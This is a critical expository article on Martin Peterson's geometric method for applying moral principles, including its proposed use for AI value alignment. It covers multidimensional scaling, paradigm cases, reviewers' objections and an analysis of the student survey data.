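# Criticisms and Open Problems of Martin Peterson's Geometric Approach to Ethics and AI Alignment

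## How is the geometric method supposed to work?

The geometric method is a procedure in applied ethics for determining which moral principle applies to a practical problem. The philosopher Martin Peterson set it out in *The Ethics of Technology: A Geometric Analysis of Five Moral Principles* (2017) and later proposed it as a way to align artificial intelligence with human values. The method represents each situation of moral choice, or case, as a point in a space. The more morally similar people judge two cases to be, the closer together they lie. A few especially clear cases, called paradigm cases, exemplify the principles, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

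Peterson received his doctorate from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2003. From 2014 he held a chair in the history and ethics of engineering at Texas A&M University, where students supplied much of the method's data. In 2026 he moved to a chair in the ethics of artificial intelligence at Southern Methodist University in Dallas.

### The problem in applied ethics

In *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"), a short Swedish presentation of the method, Peterson (2017) distinguishes normative ethics from applied ethics. In normative ethics, philosophers look for what all right acts have in common. In applied ethics, they try to determine which acts in a concrete situation we have the strongest moral reasons to believe right, given limited and sometimes unreliable information. Knowing the correct general theory would help with applied questions, but nobody knows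 for certain which theory that is. A utilitarian can advise us to maximise expected good consequences, but the advice is only as secure as utilitarianism. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested giving each theory a probability and choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. This requires a common scale for the values of rival theories, which Lockhart concedes is a difficulty.

Many applied ethicists therefore start from principles less general than a moral theory. In their textbook on biomedical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use four "mid-level" principles: autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence and justice. Each principle can be overridden by the others, so when they conflict, the doctor or ethicist has to weigh them against one another. Peterson objects that nobody can say clearly what this weighing consists of. "Weight" and "balance" are terms for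 physical objects acted on by forces, and as metaphors they give little guidance for medical decisions.

Shea's (2019) book review, *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, shows how far Peterson departs from this model. For Peterson, exactly one principle ideally settles a case, and the others get no weight. The hard question is then which principle applies, and the geometric method is meant to answer it.

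Peterson's method borrows from casuistry, an older tradition in which moralists reason from case to case. Casuistry is rooted in Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike. Someone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another has to explain the morally relevant difference. Strict casuists use no general principles, but Peterson keeps them and compares cases to decide where each one applies.

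### Concepts as regions

The geometry comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces is about concepts in general. He models a concept as a region in a space ordered by similarity. People seem to categorize a thing by judging how similar it is to typical or memorable members of the category. According to *Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?*, psychologists have found little support for the traditional view that a concept is a checklist. On that view, something is a human being if it is a mammal, is rational, and so on.

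Colour is the standard example of a conceptual space. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, describe a cone-shaped space with three dimensions (hue, chroma and lightness) in which ice blue lies nearer to light blue than to mahogany red. Their other example is a child who sees a penguin. The child has no definition of "bird", but classifies the penguin as one because it resembles a crow more than it resembles any typical fish. Peterson extended the theory to ethics, which Gärdenfors had not done, by representing moral principles in the way Gärdenfors had represented ordinary concepts.

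This step depends on two premises. The first, which is close to Aristotle's rule, is that if two cases are fully similar in every morally relevant respect, a principle that applies to one applies to the other. The second is that a case falls under a principle if it resembles one of that principle's paradigm cases more than it resembles any paradigm case of another principle. The second premise is much stronger than Aristotle's rule, which concerns cases that are alike, because it also covers a case that is not much like any paradigm case but is slightly closer to one than to the others.

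### The five principles

Peterson proposes five principles for the ethics of technology, each stating that a technological intervention to which the principle applies "is morally right only if" it meets a certain condition.

- Cost-benefit: "the net surplus of benefits over costs for all those affected" must be "at least as large as that of every alternative".
- Precaution: "reasonable precautionary measures are taken to safeguard against uncertain but non-negligible threats".
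- Sustainability: the intervention "does not lead to any significant long-term depletion" of resources, whether natural, social or economic.
- Autonomy: the intervention does "not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom" of those whom it affects.
- Fairness: the intervention "does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people affected by it".

The words "only if" make each condition necessary rather than sufficient. An intervention that fails the governing condition is wrong, but meeting the condition does not establish that it is right. The version that Verheyen and Peterson showed to respondents requires the net surplus to be "greater than" that of every alternative, so two options that tie for best both fail it, although both pass the original principle.

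The list is open. Peterson would revise it if cases turned up that none of the five could plausibly handle.

### From cases to regions

The first step is to choose cases and write them up, usually in 100 to 200 words. One case concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. An engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned that cold weather could make a seal in a fuel tank leak, but he had no data to prove it. The description ends with the question of whether it was morally right for Boisjoly's superiors to ignore the unproven warning. Other cases deal with internet censorship in China, ranking car-safety improvements by cost per life-year saved, and broadband subsidies in North Dakota.

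Next, respondents compare the cases two at a time. With *n* cases there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten cases give 45. Verheyen and Peterson asked, "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?", and respondents answered on a seven-point scale. They told respondents to disregard accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but did not specify the moral respect in which to compare the cases. Separately, respondents read the five principles and choose the one that should apply to each case.

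The researcher then averages the ratings for each pair and turns them into a map by multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places items in a space of few dimensions so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Peterson compares this to measuring the distances between far-flung cities along the curved surface of the earth and then drawing a flat map. Some distortion is unavoidable, and the technique keeps it small. (Peterson puts the number of dimensions needed for an exact representation of ten cases at up to 44. Ten points in ordinary Euclidean space never need more than nine.)

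In the variant that Verheyen and Peterson use, the computer tries to place the cases so that the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between cases *i* and *j* is close to *f*(*s*(*i*, *j*)), a linear transformation of their rated similarity. The misfit for each pair is the squared difference between these two numbers. Adding up the misfits over all pairs, dividing by the sum of the squared distances and taking the square root gives a measure called stress, which is zero for a perfect map.

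So far the map contains only cases. Placing the principles on it requires locating their paradigm cases, and Peterson allows two ways of doing this.

The *ex ante* way to choose paradigm cases is to pick them before the geometric analysis begins. Shea quotes the book's requirement of a direct reason for thinking a case "the most typical case to which *p* can be applied", where *p* is the principle. Near-unanimity among respondents might be such a reason. The *ex post* way is to start with the ordinary cases to which the principle applies and use their centre of gravity, the average of their coordinates, as the paradigm case. If a principle covers cases at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), its paradigm case is at (1, 1), even if no actual case is located there.

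Peterson calls the *ex ante* route to landmarks foundational because the chosen cases have a privileged role that later judgments do not change. The *ex post* route is coherentist because the landmark depends on how people have applied the principle to other cases, so it moves when those applications change.

The last step is to draw the borders. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, another review of the book, explains the mathematical idea, which is to assign every location in a space to the closest of a finite set of separate points. The resulting Voronoi regions together form a Voronoi tessellation. Peterson uses paradigm cases as the points. A case *x* belongs to principle *p* if *d*(*x*, *a*) < *d*(*x*, *b*), where *d* is distance, *a* is the nearest paradigm case of *p*, and *b* is the nearest paradigm case of any other principle. With ordinary distances and one paradigm case per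 principle, the borders are straight lines halfway between neighbouring paradigm cases. Regions can overlap where a principle has several paradigm cases.

### A worked example

The Swedish article prints a table of average similarity ratings for ten cases. Peterson had 583 students at Texas A&M compare the cases, and between 30 and 52 of them rated each pair. Lower numbers mean greater similarity. Two of the 45 averages are missing. The scale is one to seven in the text but zero to seven in the caption, and one average is 0.9, which is impossible on a scale that starts at one.

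The table has enough data to apply the nearest-case rule by hand. The calculation below, which is not Peterson's, treats cases 1, 4 and 5 as if they were the paradigm cases of three different principles, for illustration, and uses the printed averages without scaling. Case 1 is the Challenger disaster, but the article does not say which cases the other numbers stand for.

| Ordinary case | Distance to case 1 | Distance to case 4 | Distance to case 5 | Nearest |
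|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | Case 5, by 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | missing | Undecided |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Tie between 1 and 4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.9 | Case 5, by 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie between 4 and 5 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | Case 1, by 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 | Case 5, by 0.2 |

Case 7 is the kind of case the method's supporters would hope for, because it is almost identical to case 5, but that is obvious without a map. Case 10 is more typical of the method's problems. It lies 2.1 from case 1, 4.3 from case 4 and 1.9 from case 5, so only the principle that case 5 represents applies to it. But it is closer to case 5 than to case 1 by only 0.2. Peterson reports a standard deviation of just over 1.0 for each comparison. With 30 to 52 raters, the standard error of a single average is roughly 0.14 to 0.18, and the standard error of the difference between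 two averages from separate groups is about 0.20 to 0.26. Another group of students could easily have placed case 10 closer to case 1.

The scaling step cannot be exact, because no map can match all the raw numbers. The students put cases 5 and 7 at 0.9 apart and cases 5 and 8 at 2.5 apart, so on any map cases 7 and 8 should be at most 3.4 apart, but the students put them at 4.4. Adding 1.0 to every number would remove this conflict, and the linear transformation in Verheyen and Peterson's variant permits that kind of adjustment, but it also changes the proportions between the distances.

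Peterson's own analysis uses the scaled map and all five principles. On the Challenger case, 89.5 per cent of the students chose the precautionary principle. Peterson considers this practically unanimous, given that students do not always read survey questions, and takes it as evidence that paradigm cases exist. The students were much more divided on the ordinary cases.

For the main map, Peterson located the paradigm cases *ex post* and then checked whether each case lay in the region of the principle that most students had chosen for it. All but two did. Students preferred precaution for both of these, but one lay in the sustainability region and the other in the fairness region. Peterson takes the result to show that people judge moral similarity fairly coherently.

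That is a reasonable reading, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. Peterson uses the students' choices of principle to locate the centres of gravity, then compares the regions around those centres with the same choices, so some of the agreement comes from the procedure itself. The map marks eight ordinary cases. Four are precautionary, and half of those fell outside their own region. Sustainability and fairness apparently have one case each, and a single case is its own centre of gravity, so it cannot fall in the wrong region. A harder test would compute the centres from some of the cases and use them to predict the students' choices in the rest.

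### The step to AI

In 2019 Peterson extended the method to autonomous systems. He started from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how we can build such systems with values that "are aligned with those of the human race". A common approach uses a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for the machine to maximise. Someone has to specify that function or find a way for the machine to learn it. Peterson claims that designers can instead represent moral principles as Voronoi regions, without specifying a utility function in advance.

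Peterson uses self-driving cars as one example. In 2016 a manager at Mercedes-Benz announced that autonomous vehicles should always put their occupants' safety before that of pedestrians. A designer following the geometric method would instead ask which paradigm case the traffic situation most resembles and then apply the corresponding principle.

In the 2019 article, Peterson defends only a "moderate value alignment thesis", which holds that designers can align a machine with human values without first deciding which ethical theory is true. Peterson also leaves open whether some utility function could reproduce the method's verdicts. The method's supposed advantage is practical, since a machine could follow it without anyone explicitly assigning utilities to outcomes.

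The size of that advantage depends on where a case falls. In the cost-benefit region, the governing principle requires comparing net benefits, so the machine still needs numbers for outcomes. The method also requires a location for each new case, and in the surveys that location comes from human ratings. A self-driving car has no time to collect ratings before it brakes, so a working system would need to estimate moral similarity automatically. Those estimates would have to agree with human ratings in situations that nobody has yet rated.

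Peterson then turned from building aligned systems to measuring how well aligned they are. "How to measure value alignment in AI", which Peterson wrote with Gärdenfors, develops the geometric approach into a measure of alignment. It appeared online in 2023 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024. Peterson returned to measurement in "Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025).

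## What is being compared, and why these principles and dimensions?

Peterson bases his map of moral space on answers to a single question: how similar are two cases "from a moral point of view"? Respondents decide what to compare. Two reviewers of the book thought this was a fundamental mistake, and both also asked why the map should have exactly five principles.

### Similar in what respect?

In a review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette (2017) calls the survey question conceptually incoherent. The argument comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them similar has no definite meaning until someone names the respect. Before comparing two cases, Shrader-Frechette would want to know whether to compare them for fairness, consent to risk, catastrophic consequences or something else.

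The problem gets worse when a researcher pools respondents' answers. One respondent may rate the similarity of two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, while another rates the same pair by fairness. Peterson then has "a common, moral-similarity label, but no common concept", and it is unclear what the average of their ratings measures.

Lokhorst makes the same objection with a list of 120 virtues, any of which could be the respect in which cases are compared. Most of them pose little problem, since people are unlikely to compare the Challenger launch with Chinese internet censorship by punctuality or humour. Shrader-Frechette's examples, catastrophe and fairness, are harder to dismiss because both are plainly moral considerations and a sensible person could compare cases by either.

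Peterson replied to this objection in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2018 and again in the 2019 article on AI. He argues that the critics do not know multidimensional scaling well enough. Researchers use the technique to find dimensions that nobody specified in advance. For example, people can rate pairs of colour samples for similarity without having heard of hue, and scaling their ratings arranges the hues in a circle in the right order.

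Peterson also doubts that people could compare cases accurately along dimensions fixed beforehand. Shrader-Frechette answers that if people cannot rate similarity in a named respect, there is no reason to trust their ratings in an unnamed one. This argument is too quick, because most of us can see that two sisters look alike without being able to say whether it is the nose or the jaw. Shrader-Frechette raises a better question in asking why anyone should trust a researcher to identify the hidden dimensions afterwards. A physicist can check the result for colour by measuring wavelengths, but no instrument measures the moral position of a case.

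A tidy map can leave much unsettled, as an invented example shows. Respondents compare four cases, one for each combination of catastrophic or not and fair or not. They rate each pair from 1 (fully alike) to 7 (not alike at all), half of them based only on catastrophe and half only on fairness.

| Pair of cases | Rating by catastrophe | Rating by fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in fairness | 1 | 7 | 4 |
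| Differ only in catastrophe | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Differ in both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Verheyen and Peterson's variant allows a linear transformation of the averages. Adding about 3.24 to each one places the four cases exactly at the corners of a square, with sides of 7.24 and diagonals of 10.24, so stress is zero. A researcher could correctly label one axis "catastrophe" and the other "fairness", even though no respondent used both considerations. The averages could have been exactly the same if every respondent had given both considerations equal weight.

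Peterson is therefore right that a researcher may legitimately ask an open question about similarity and look for the dimensions later. But a good fit to the averages cannot show that respondents share those dimensions. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to check the individual ratings, which in this example would split into two groups.

A good fit also cannot show that the dimensions are moral. Scaling can produce a map from ratings of any kind, including those of students who matched cases by how technical they sounded. Telling students to ignore accidental similarities presumably helps, but it does not show which similarities they used.

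Shrader-Frechette's further objection, that Peterson contradicts himself, seems weaker. Peterson treats "case" as a primitive concept and similarity as a matter of intuition, yet holds that similarity depends on "the nature of the cases". But a primitive concept is only one that a theory leaves undefined. Geometry, for example, can leave "point" undefined, and we can still tell one point from another.

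### What the descriptions leave out

Respondents compare short case descriptions, and the writer of each description chooses which facts to include. Shrader-Frechette gives two examples from the book. The greenhouse-gas description contains a short quotation about the human contribution to rising emissions, but nothing on the costs and benefits of reducing them, or on the poorer countries that emitted least and will suffer most. The description of Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power mentions the Fukushima meltdowns and nuclear power's 22 per cent share of German electricity, but not who would pay for an accident. Most respondents chose sustainability for the first case and precaution for the second. Shrader-Frechette thinks fuller descriptions might have led them to choose other principles as well.

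Verheyen and Peterson concede something similar about the Challenger case. They think it would probably move into a grey area where cost-benefit and precaution both apply if the description included figures for the cost of postponing the launch. Nearly nine in ten of Peterson's students agreed on this case, and it is his main evidence that paradigm cases exist. Some of that agreement may therefore come from what the description leaves out. Any short description must omit something, but a point on the map represents the case as described, and the situation as an engineer with more information knows it may belong at a different point.

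### An apparent contradiction about paradigm cases

Lokhorst also found two passages on page 19 of the book that seem to conflict. In one, Peterson starts from "nonparadigmatic cases we feel reasonably certain about" and averages their coordinates to locate the paradigm cases. In the other, the first of his four steps is to identify paradigm cases about which there is "no or negligible doubt". Lokhorst suggests changing "nonparadigmatic" to "paradigmatic" in the first passage.

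That would make things worse, because a reader would then have to average the paradigm cases in order to locate them. The passages are consistent as they stand if the first describes the *ex post* method and the four steps describe the *ex ante* method. Peterson moves from one method to the other without warning, so the confusion is understandable.

The two methods can still lead to different verdicts. Peterson's Swedish article includes a map made with each method. On the *ex post* map, every case for which most students chose cost-benefit lies in the cost-benefit region. On the *ex ante* map, precaution has two paradigm cases, and an ordinary cost-benefit case falls under either cost-benefit or precaution, depending on which of these paradigm cases is used. Peterson remarks that the *ex ante* method is perhaps sometimes more reasonable, but the article gives no rule for choosing between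 the two methods.

### Why five principles?

The four steps also affect the number of principles. In the second step, the researcher finds the principle that best accounts for each paradigm case, and these principles make up the list. Someone who starts from different paradigm cases may end up with different principles.

Peterson nevertheless claims in the book that the five principles are "necessary and jointly sufficient" for analysing ethical issues about technology. Both reviewers object that Peterson never defends this. Lokhorst points out that four or six principles would partition the space just as well, and asks why the list omits maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The five look to Lokhorst like a list of topics that happen to be fashionable in engineering ethics.

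Shrader-Frechette suggests that one missing topic is informed consent, which is central to medical ethics. Only one of the book's fifteen case descriptions mentions anything like a lack of consent. Peterson could try to cover consent with the autonomy principle, but he treats autonomy as valuable only as a means, much like money. Shrader-Frechette doubts that such a principle would protect people from life-threatening risks they never accepted.

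Peterson can consistently claim that the five principles are sufficient and all necessary while being willing to revise the list. But that willingness makes the claim a conjecture that cases can refute. The five are not sufficient if some case fits none of them, and they are not all necessary if four of them could handle every case.

In Verheyen and Peterson's two surveys, respondents chose "none of the principles listed here" only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. The highest figure for a single case was 11 per cent, for a precaution case in one of the surveys. This seems to support the claim that the five principles are sufficient, but Verheyen and Peterson had selected the cases to fit those principles, two for each, so the cases were unlikely to reveal a missing sixth.

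The autonomy and fairness cases overlapped until Verheyen and Peterson added a third dimension, and they accept that one could take this as a reason to prefer four principles, with autonomy and fairness combined. In a footnote they warn that it may be hard to formulate a single principle that covers fairness and autonomy and nothing else. Even if it is, that difficulty is weak evidence that people have two separate principles in mind. Verheyen and Peterson leave open how different two groups of cases must be to count as distinct, and suggest deciding this with clustering, a family of statistical methods for sorting items into groups.

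It is unclear even how to count the principles already on the list. Shea reports that the book contains four versions of the precautionary principle, one about permissible actions and three about permissible beliefs. If each version counts separately, the list has eight principles. The meaning of "fair" also varies with a case's location in moral space.

Lokhorst asks why Peterson did not use factor analysis or principal component analysis to find which principles matter. These techniques reduce many measurements to a few underlying axes, whereas Peterson's principles are regions. The number of axes does not determine the number of regions. For example, colour space has three dimensions, but English speakers divide it into many more regions, including red, brown and pink. Peterson's Swedish article also already uses classical multidimensional scaling, which gives the same axes as principal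 component analysis when the distances are exactly Euclidean. Lokhorst needs a way to choose principles that does not depend on the author's preferences. Clustering would come closer, if someone without the five principles in mind selected the cases.

Lokhorst concludes that "nothing depends on" the claim, since the geometry works with any number of principles. It does, but adding a principle can change the verdicts. The following example uses the students' averages, but the calculation is not Peterson's. With cases 1, 4 and 5 as the paradigm cases, as in the earlier worked example, case 2 is closest to case 5, at a distance of 3.2. If case 9 becomes the paradigm case of a fourth principle, case 2 falls under that principle instead, because case 9 is only 2.5 away. For Beauchamp and Childress, an additional principle is one more thing to weigh, whereas for Peterson it takes over cases from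 neighbouring principles, which then no longer apply to those cases at all. Peterson therefore needs an argument for having five principles more than Beauchamp and Childress need one for having four.

### The meaning and number of the dimensions

The dimensions are Peterson's closest answer to the question "similar in what respect?". According to Shea, the book interprets them as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea finds this plausible but wanted more argument for it, because the dimensions are so important for understanding how the principles relate.

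More argument is needed because multidimensional scaling positions the cases but does not label the dimensions. Peterson writes that it is "up to the researcher to propose a plausible interpretation". In ordinary multidimensional scaling, even the direction of the axes is arbitrary, since rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. One could test the labels by asking a separate group to rate each case for the freedom at stake, the uncertainty of the threat and how far ahead the consequences lie, then checking whether each set of ratings rises steadily in some direction across the map. With only ten cases, though, a good fit could easily occur by chance.

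The three labels correspond closely to three of the principles: autonomy, precaution and sustainability. This may be because the students saw the cases in those terms, or because a researcher who had chosen the cases with the principles in mind recognised them in the result. Uncertainty and time are also not distinctively moral, since an insurer could sort the same cases by both without considering whether anyone had acted wrongly. These doubts do not affect which paradigm case is nearest, because the rule uses only distances, but they leave Goodman's question without a secure answer.

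Peterson gives 44 as the maximum number of dimensions, but the limit for ten cases is nine, because two points lie on a line and each further point adds at most one dimension. Peterson may have counted comparisons instead of cases, since ten cases form 45 pairs and 44 is one less than that. The mistake does not affect the map, which has only two dimensions.

### Do the averages fit in a space at all?

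Adding dimensions does not help if the numbers cannot be distances. Distances in any metric space satisfy the triangle inequality, *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*), which means that a detour is at least as long as the direct route. In the students' averages, cases 5, 7 and 8 violate this inequality by 1.0, as the earlier worked example showed. The table has all the averages for 104 sets of three cases, and this is the only set that violates it. These calculations are again not Peterson's.

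A misprint is a more likely explanation than chance, since the discrepancy of 1.0 is three to four times its standard error. For six other cases, the distances to case 5 and to case 7 differ by at most 0.4, but for case 8 they differ by 1.9. The suspicious figure of 2.5 for cases 5 and 8 is also the same as the figure next to it in the table, for cases 4 and 8. If the correct figure is closer to 4.4, the violation disappears, and so does the tie for case 8 in the earlier worked example.

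Another possible explanation leads back to Goodman. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that Jamaica was similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. People compared each pair in a different respect. If the students did this with cases 7, 5 and 8, their ratings would show the same pattern, but one doubtful triple is not enough to tell whether they did.

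Adding 1.0 to every distance repairs the violation, though an exact Euclidean map might require a larger constant. Either constant keeps the distances in the same order, so if the researcher has chosen the paradigm cases *ex ante* and compares the averages directly, each case keeps its nearest paradigm case. But adding a constant changes the proportions between the distances. Cases 4 and 5 are 5.3 times as far apart as cases 5 and 7 before the addition, and only about three times as far apart afterwards. This can move the centres of gravity in the *ex post* method, which also moves the borders.

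Peterson admits in the Swedish article that Euclidean distance is not a self-evident assumption and that other representations are sometimes justified. Switching to another metric would not remove a violation of the triangle inequality, because every metric must satisfy it. Verheyen and Peterson mention a more radical alternative in a footnote, which is to describe cases by their overlapping and distinctive features, using clusters or trees instead of a geometric space. A case could then belong to several clusters at once, as Cuba does in Tversky's example. But without Voronoi regions, Peterson would need a different rule for deciding which principle applies.

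## Whose judgments are counted, and do they agree?

If respondents compare cases by different standards, the average of their judgments may not match anyone's view. Shrader-Frechette and Lokhorst both raised this worry, and Peterson's 2018 reply contained no new data. Verheyen and Peterson therefore ran a new survey, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021.

### The survey

The respondents were 475 students in a mandatory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M, who took part for course credit. Verheyen and Peterson excluded 83 for failing an attention check, not understanding the instructions or admitting to too little effort. The remaining 392 each rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases and chose a principle, or "none", for each case. In Peterson's earlier survey, each student had compared only a few of the pairs.

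The survey had two versions. In Survey A, 173 students chose principles and then rated similarity. In Survey B, 219 students rated similarity first, before seeing any principles.

These were the two intended paradigm cases for each principle:

- Cost-benefit: car-safety improvements, and the cost of carbon dioxide emissions.
- Precaution: the Challenger launch, and trichloroethylene, a solvent that may cause cancer.
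- Sustainability: a Florida water reservoir, and biofuels.
- Autonomy: internet censorship in China, and a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.
- Fairness: broadband in North Dakota, and a SpaceX launchpad that puts a small village at risk.

### Results in the method's favour

The average ratings were very stable. Verheyen and Peterson split the students into two groups, correlated the groups' averages and corrected for the smaller group size. The reliability was 0.99 in both surveys. A value of 1 would mean that a second sample of the same size reproduced the averages perfectly.

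The maps also fitted the averages better than chance would explain. Verheyen and Peterson scaled 10,000 sets of random numbers and set the threshold three standard deviations below the mean stress of the resulting maps. In two dimensions the threshold was 0.174, and the real maps had a stress of 0.155 (Survey A) and 0.167 (Survey B). In three dimensions the threshold was 0.092, and both real maps were only just below it at 0.088. Verheyen and Peterson also ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the real averages among the pairs and scaled them again. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand fitted as well as the original.

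On the three-dimensional maps, the two cases for each principle lay close together in both Survey A and Survey B, so the list of principles in the survey cannot have suggested the grouping. The same layout would hardly have appeared in two separate groups if every student had used a private standard with nothing in common with anyone else's, so Shrader-Frechette's objection fails in its most extreme form.

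### Stable averages and divided individuals

Individual students agreed much less than the averages suggest. The mean correlation between two students' similarity ratings was 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

The Spearman-Brown formula explains how both results can be true. If *k* people's ratings have a mean correlation of *r*, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

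For Survey A, this gives 173 × 0.29 / (1 + 172 × 0.29) = 50.17 / 50.88, or about 0.99. Verheyen and Peterson used the formula to correct their split-half correlations. The table below instead applies it to the correlations between individuals, which gives values close to those they report.

| Students averaged | Mean correlation | Reliability by the formula | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
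| 173 (all of Survey A) | 0.29 | 0.986 | 0.99 |
| 17 (a tenth of Survey A) | 0.29 | 0.874 | 0.88 |
| 219 (all of Survey B) | 0.23 | 0.985 | 0.99 |
| 22 (a tenth of Survey B) | 0.23 | 0.868 | 0.86 |

The reliability of 0.99 means that another large group of similar students would probably produce the same average, but it doesn't show that many of them hold the average view. With 173 students, even a mean correlation of 0.10 would give a reliability of 0.95. The stability of the average is therefore no reason to apply it to every student.

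The low correlations do not prove deep moral disagreement either. If each student's ratings consist of a shared part and an individual part, the shared part accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in Survey A and 23 per cent in Survey B. The rest could reflect moral disagreement, haste or indecision. The median student finished in 26 minutes, or less than half a minute per answer, including the time to read the cases. Students rated each pair only once, so nobody can tell how much of the variation was noise. Asking them again a few weeks later would help, because only real disagreements should persist.

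The choices of principle show more agreement. Verheyen and Peterson measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.44 in Survey A and 0.47 in Survey B. The published percentages for Survey A imply that two students drawn at random would choose the same principle for a case about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.55 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.44.

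Only 9 per cent of the students sorted all ten cases as Verheyen and Peterson had intended, but that is a strict standard. On average, students chose the intended principle for about seven cases, and it was the most popular choice in every case. Its share of the responses varied widely, however. For the Challenger launch, 86 per cent of respondents in Survey A chose precaution. For the carbon dioxide case, 46 per cent chose cost-benefit and 33 per cent chose sustainability, a closer split than one would expect for a paradigm case.

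### Can people share a space and weight it differently?

A good fit to averages is weak evidence about individuals. Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994) warn in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* that averaging changes the structure of similarity data, so scaling often fits the averages very well even when it fits none of the individuals. Verheyen and Peterson cite this paper for the point that a shared map requires reliable averages, but the paper also shows that reliable averages are not enough.

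Their better defence is individual differences scaling, which uses each student's own ratings. The technique produces one group map and gives each person a weight for each dimension. Multiplying the coordinates by these weights stretches or shrinks the map for that person. Suppose two cases lie at (0, 0) and (3, 4), which are 5 units apart. For someone with weights of 2 and 0.5, the second case moves to (6, 2), and the distance grows to about 6.3.

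This allows for a kind of disagreement that Shrader-Frechette's objection leaves out. One student may care mainly about catastrophe and another mainly about fairness, yet both may recognise the same two dimensions. The group maps closely resembled the maps from the averages. If the students had split completely, with some caring only about catastrophe and the rest only about fairness, each would have had a weight near zero on one dimension. The lowest weight for any student on any dimension was 0.76, which counts against such a split.

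It is less clear that the weights show how well each student's ratings match the map. Verheyen and Peterson expect weights near zero when a student's ratings don't match it. But if the program fits distances directly, as their ordinary scaling does, unrelated ratings can get a substantial weight. For example, if four pairs of cases have distances of 1, 1, 3 and 3 on the group map, and a student rates their dissimilarity as 1, 3, 1 and 3, the correlation is zero, but the single weight that minimises the squared errors is 0.8.

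A more direct measure is the stress for each person, which is lower when the weighted map fits that person's ratings better. Verheyen and Peterson do not report the stress values, but they report that stress rose with the number of cases for which a student chose an unintended principle (correlations between 0.26 and 0.35). They take this to mean that students who saw different principles at work also saw different similarities. That may be right, but a student who clicked through the survey without much thought would also do badly on both tasks.

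Verheyen and Peterson also use the ratings to argue that no single principle, such as Mill's or Kant's, can explain how people judge similarity. They reason that students who judged only by Kant's categorical imperative would have rated any two cases that satisfy it as fully alike, and any case that satisfies it as maximally different from one that violates it. The ratings were not polarised in this way. However, someone who follows a single principle can still make finer distinctions. A utilitarian may think two acts are both wrong and still find them very different, because one does far more harm.

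### Where the structure breaks down

The map depends on having two cases for each principle. With five principles, there are 32 ways to keep only one case for each. Verheyen and Peterson scaled all 32 sets for both surveys, and the large majority failed the permutation test in both two and three dimensions. They reached a similar conclusion with another 204 students, who rated only five cases.

They infer that the structure is "mostly local", meaning that it comes mainly from the two cases for the same principle being close together, and that the map represents short distances better than long ones. This is a limitation for Peterson's method because where the borders fall depends on the longer distances.

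Still, the failed tests do not prove that the longer distances are meaningless. Five cases have only ten distances between them, and a three-dimensional map of five points has nine coordinates that the program can adjust freely. Such a map fits almost any ten numbers, shuffled or not, so the test has little chance of detecting a real pattern.

There is also some evidence that the longer distances are meaningful. Verheyen and Peterson made another map from the choices of principle alone, counting two cases as similar when a student chose the same principle for both. It closely resembled the map from the similarity ratings, including its overall layout. The two maps came from the same students but from different tasks.

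Small samples were a further problem. Verheyen and Peterson drew 100 random samples of each size from each survey and counted how many failed the stress test, the permutation test or both.

| Students in sample | Two dimensions, Survey A | Two dimensions, Survey B | Three dimensions, Survey A | Three dimensions, Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
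| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

Averages from about 20 students already have a reliability of nearly 0.9, yet up to half of the maps failed. The design differs too much from that of Peterson's 2017 survey for a direct comparison, but the survey's 30 to 52 raters per pair are few enough to raise a similar concern.

### Students and philosophers

The ethics board asked Verheyen and Peterson not to collect demographic information, so they give the university's figures for the students they invited. About 78 per cent were men, and 88 per cent were between 18 and 25. About 47 per cent were White, 21 per cent Hispanic, 15 per cent international and 12 per cent Asian. Without information about individual respondents, nobody can check whether men and women, or Texans and foreign students, placed the cases differently. The respondents were all engineering students at one university, and a more varied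 population would probably agree less than they did.

The students' course is another possible source of bias. Lokhorst had complained that the five principles were already well known to students of engineering ethics. Verheyen and Peterson say the students in Survey B had no previous exposure to the principles, but the order of the tasks ensures only that they had not seen them earlier in the survey. Peterson was one of eight instructors who taught engineering ethics at Texas A&M in 2019, the year the study received ethics approval, so some students may well have met the principles in class.

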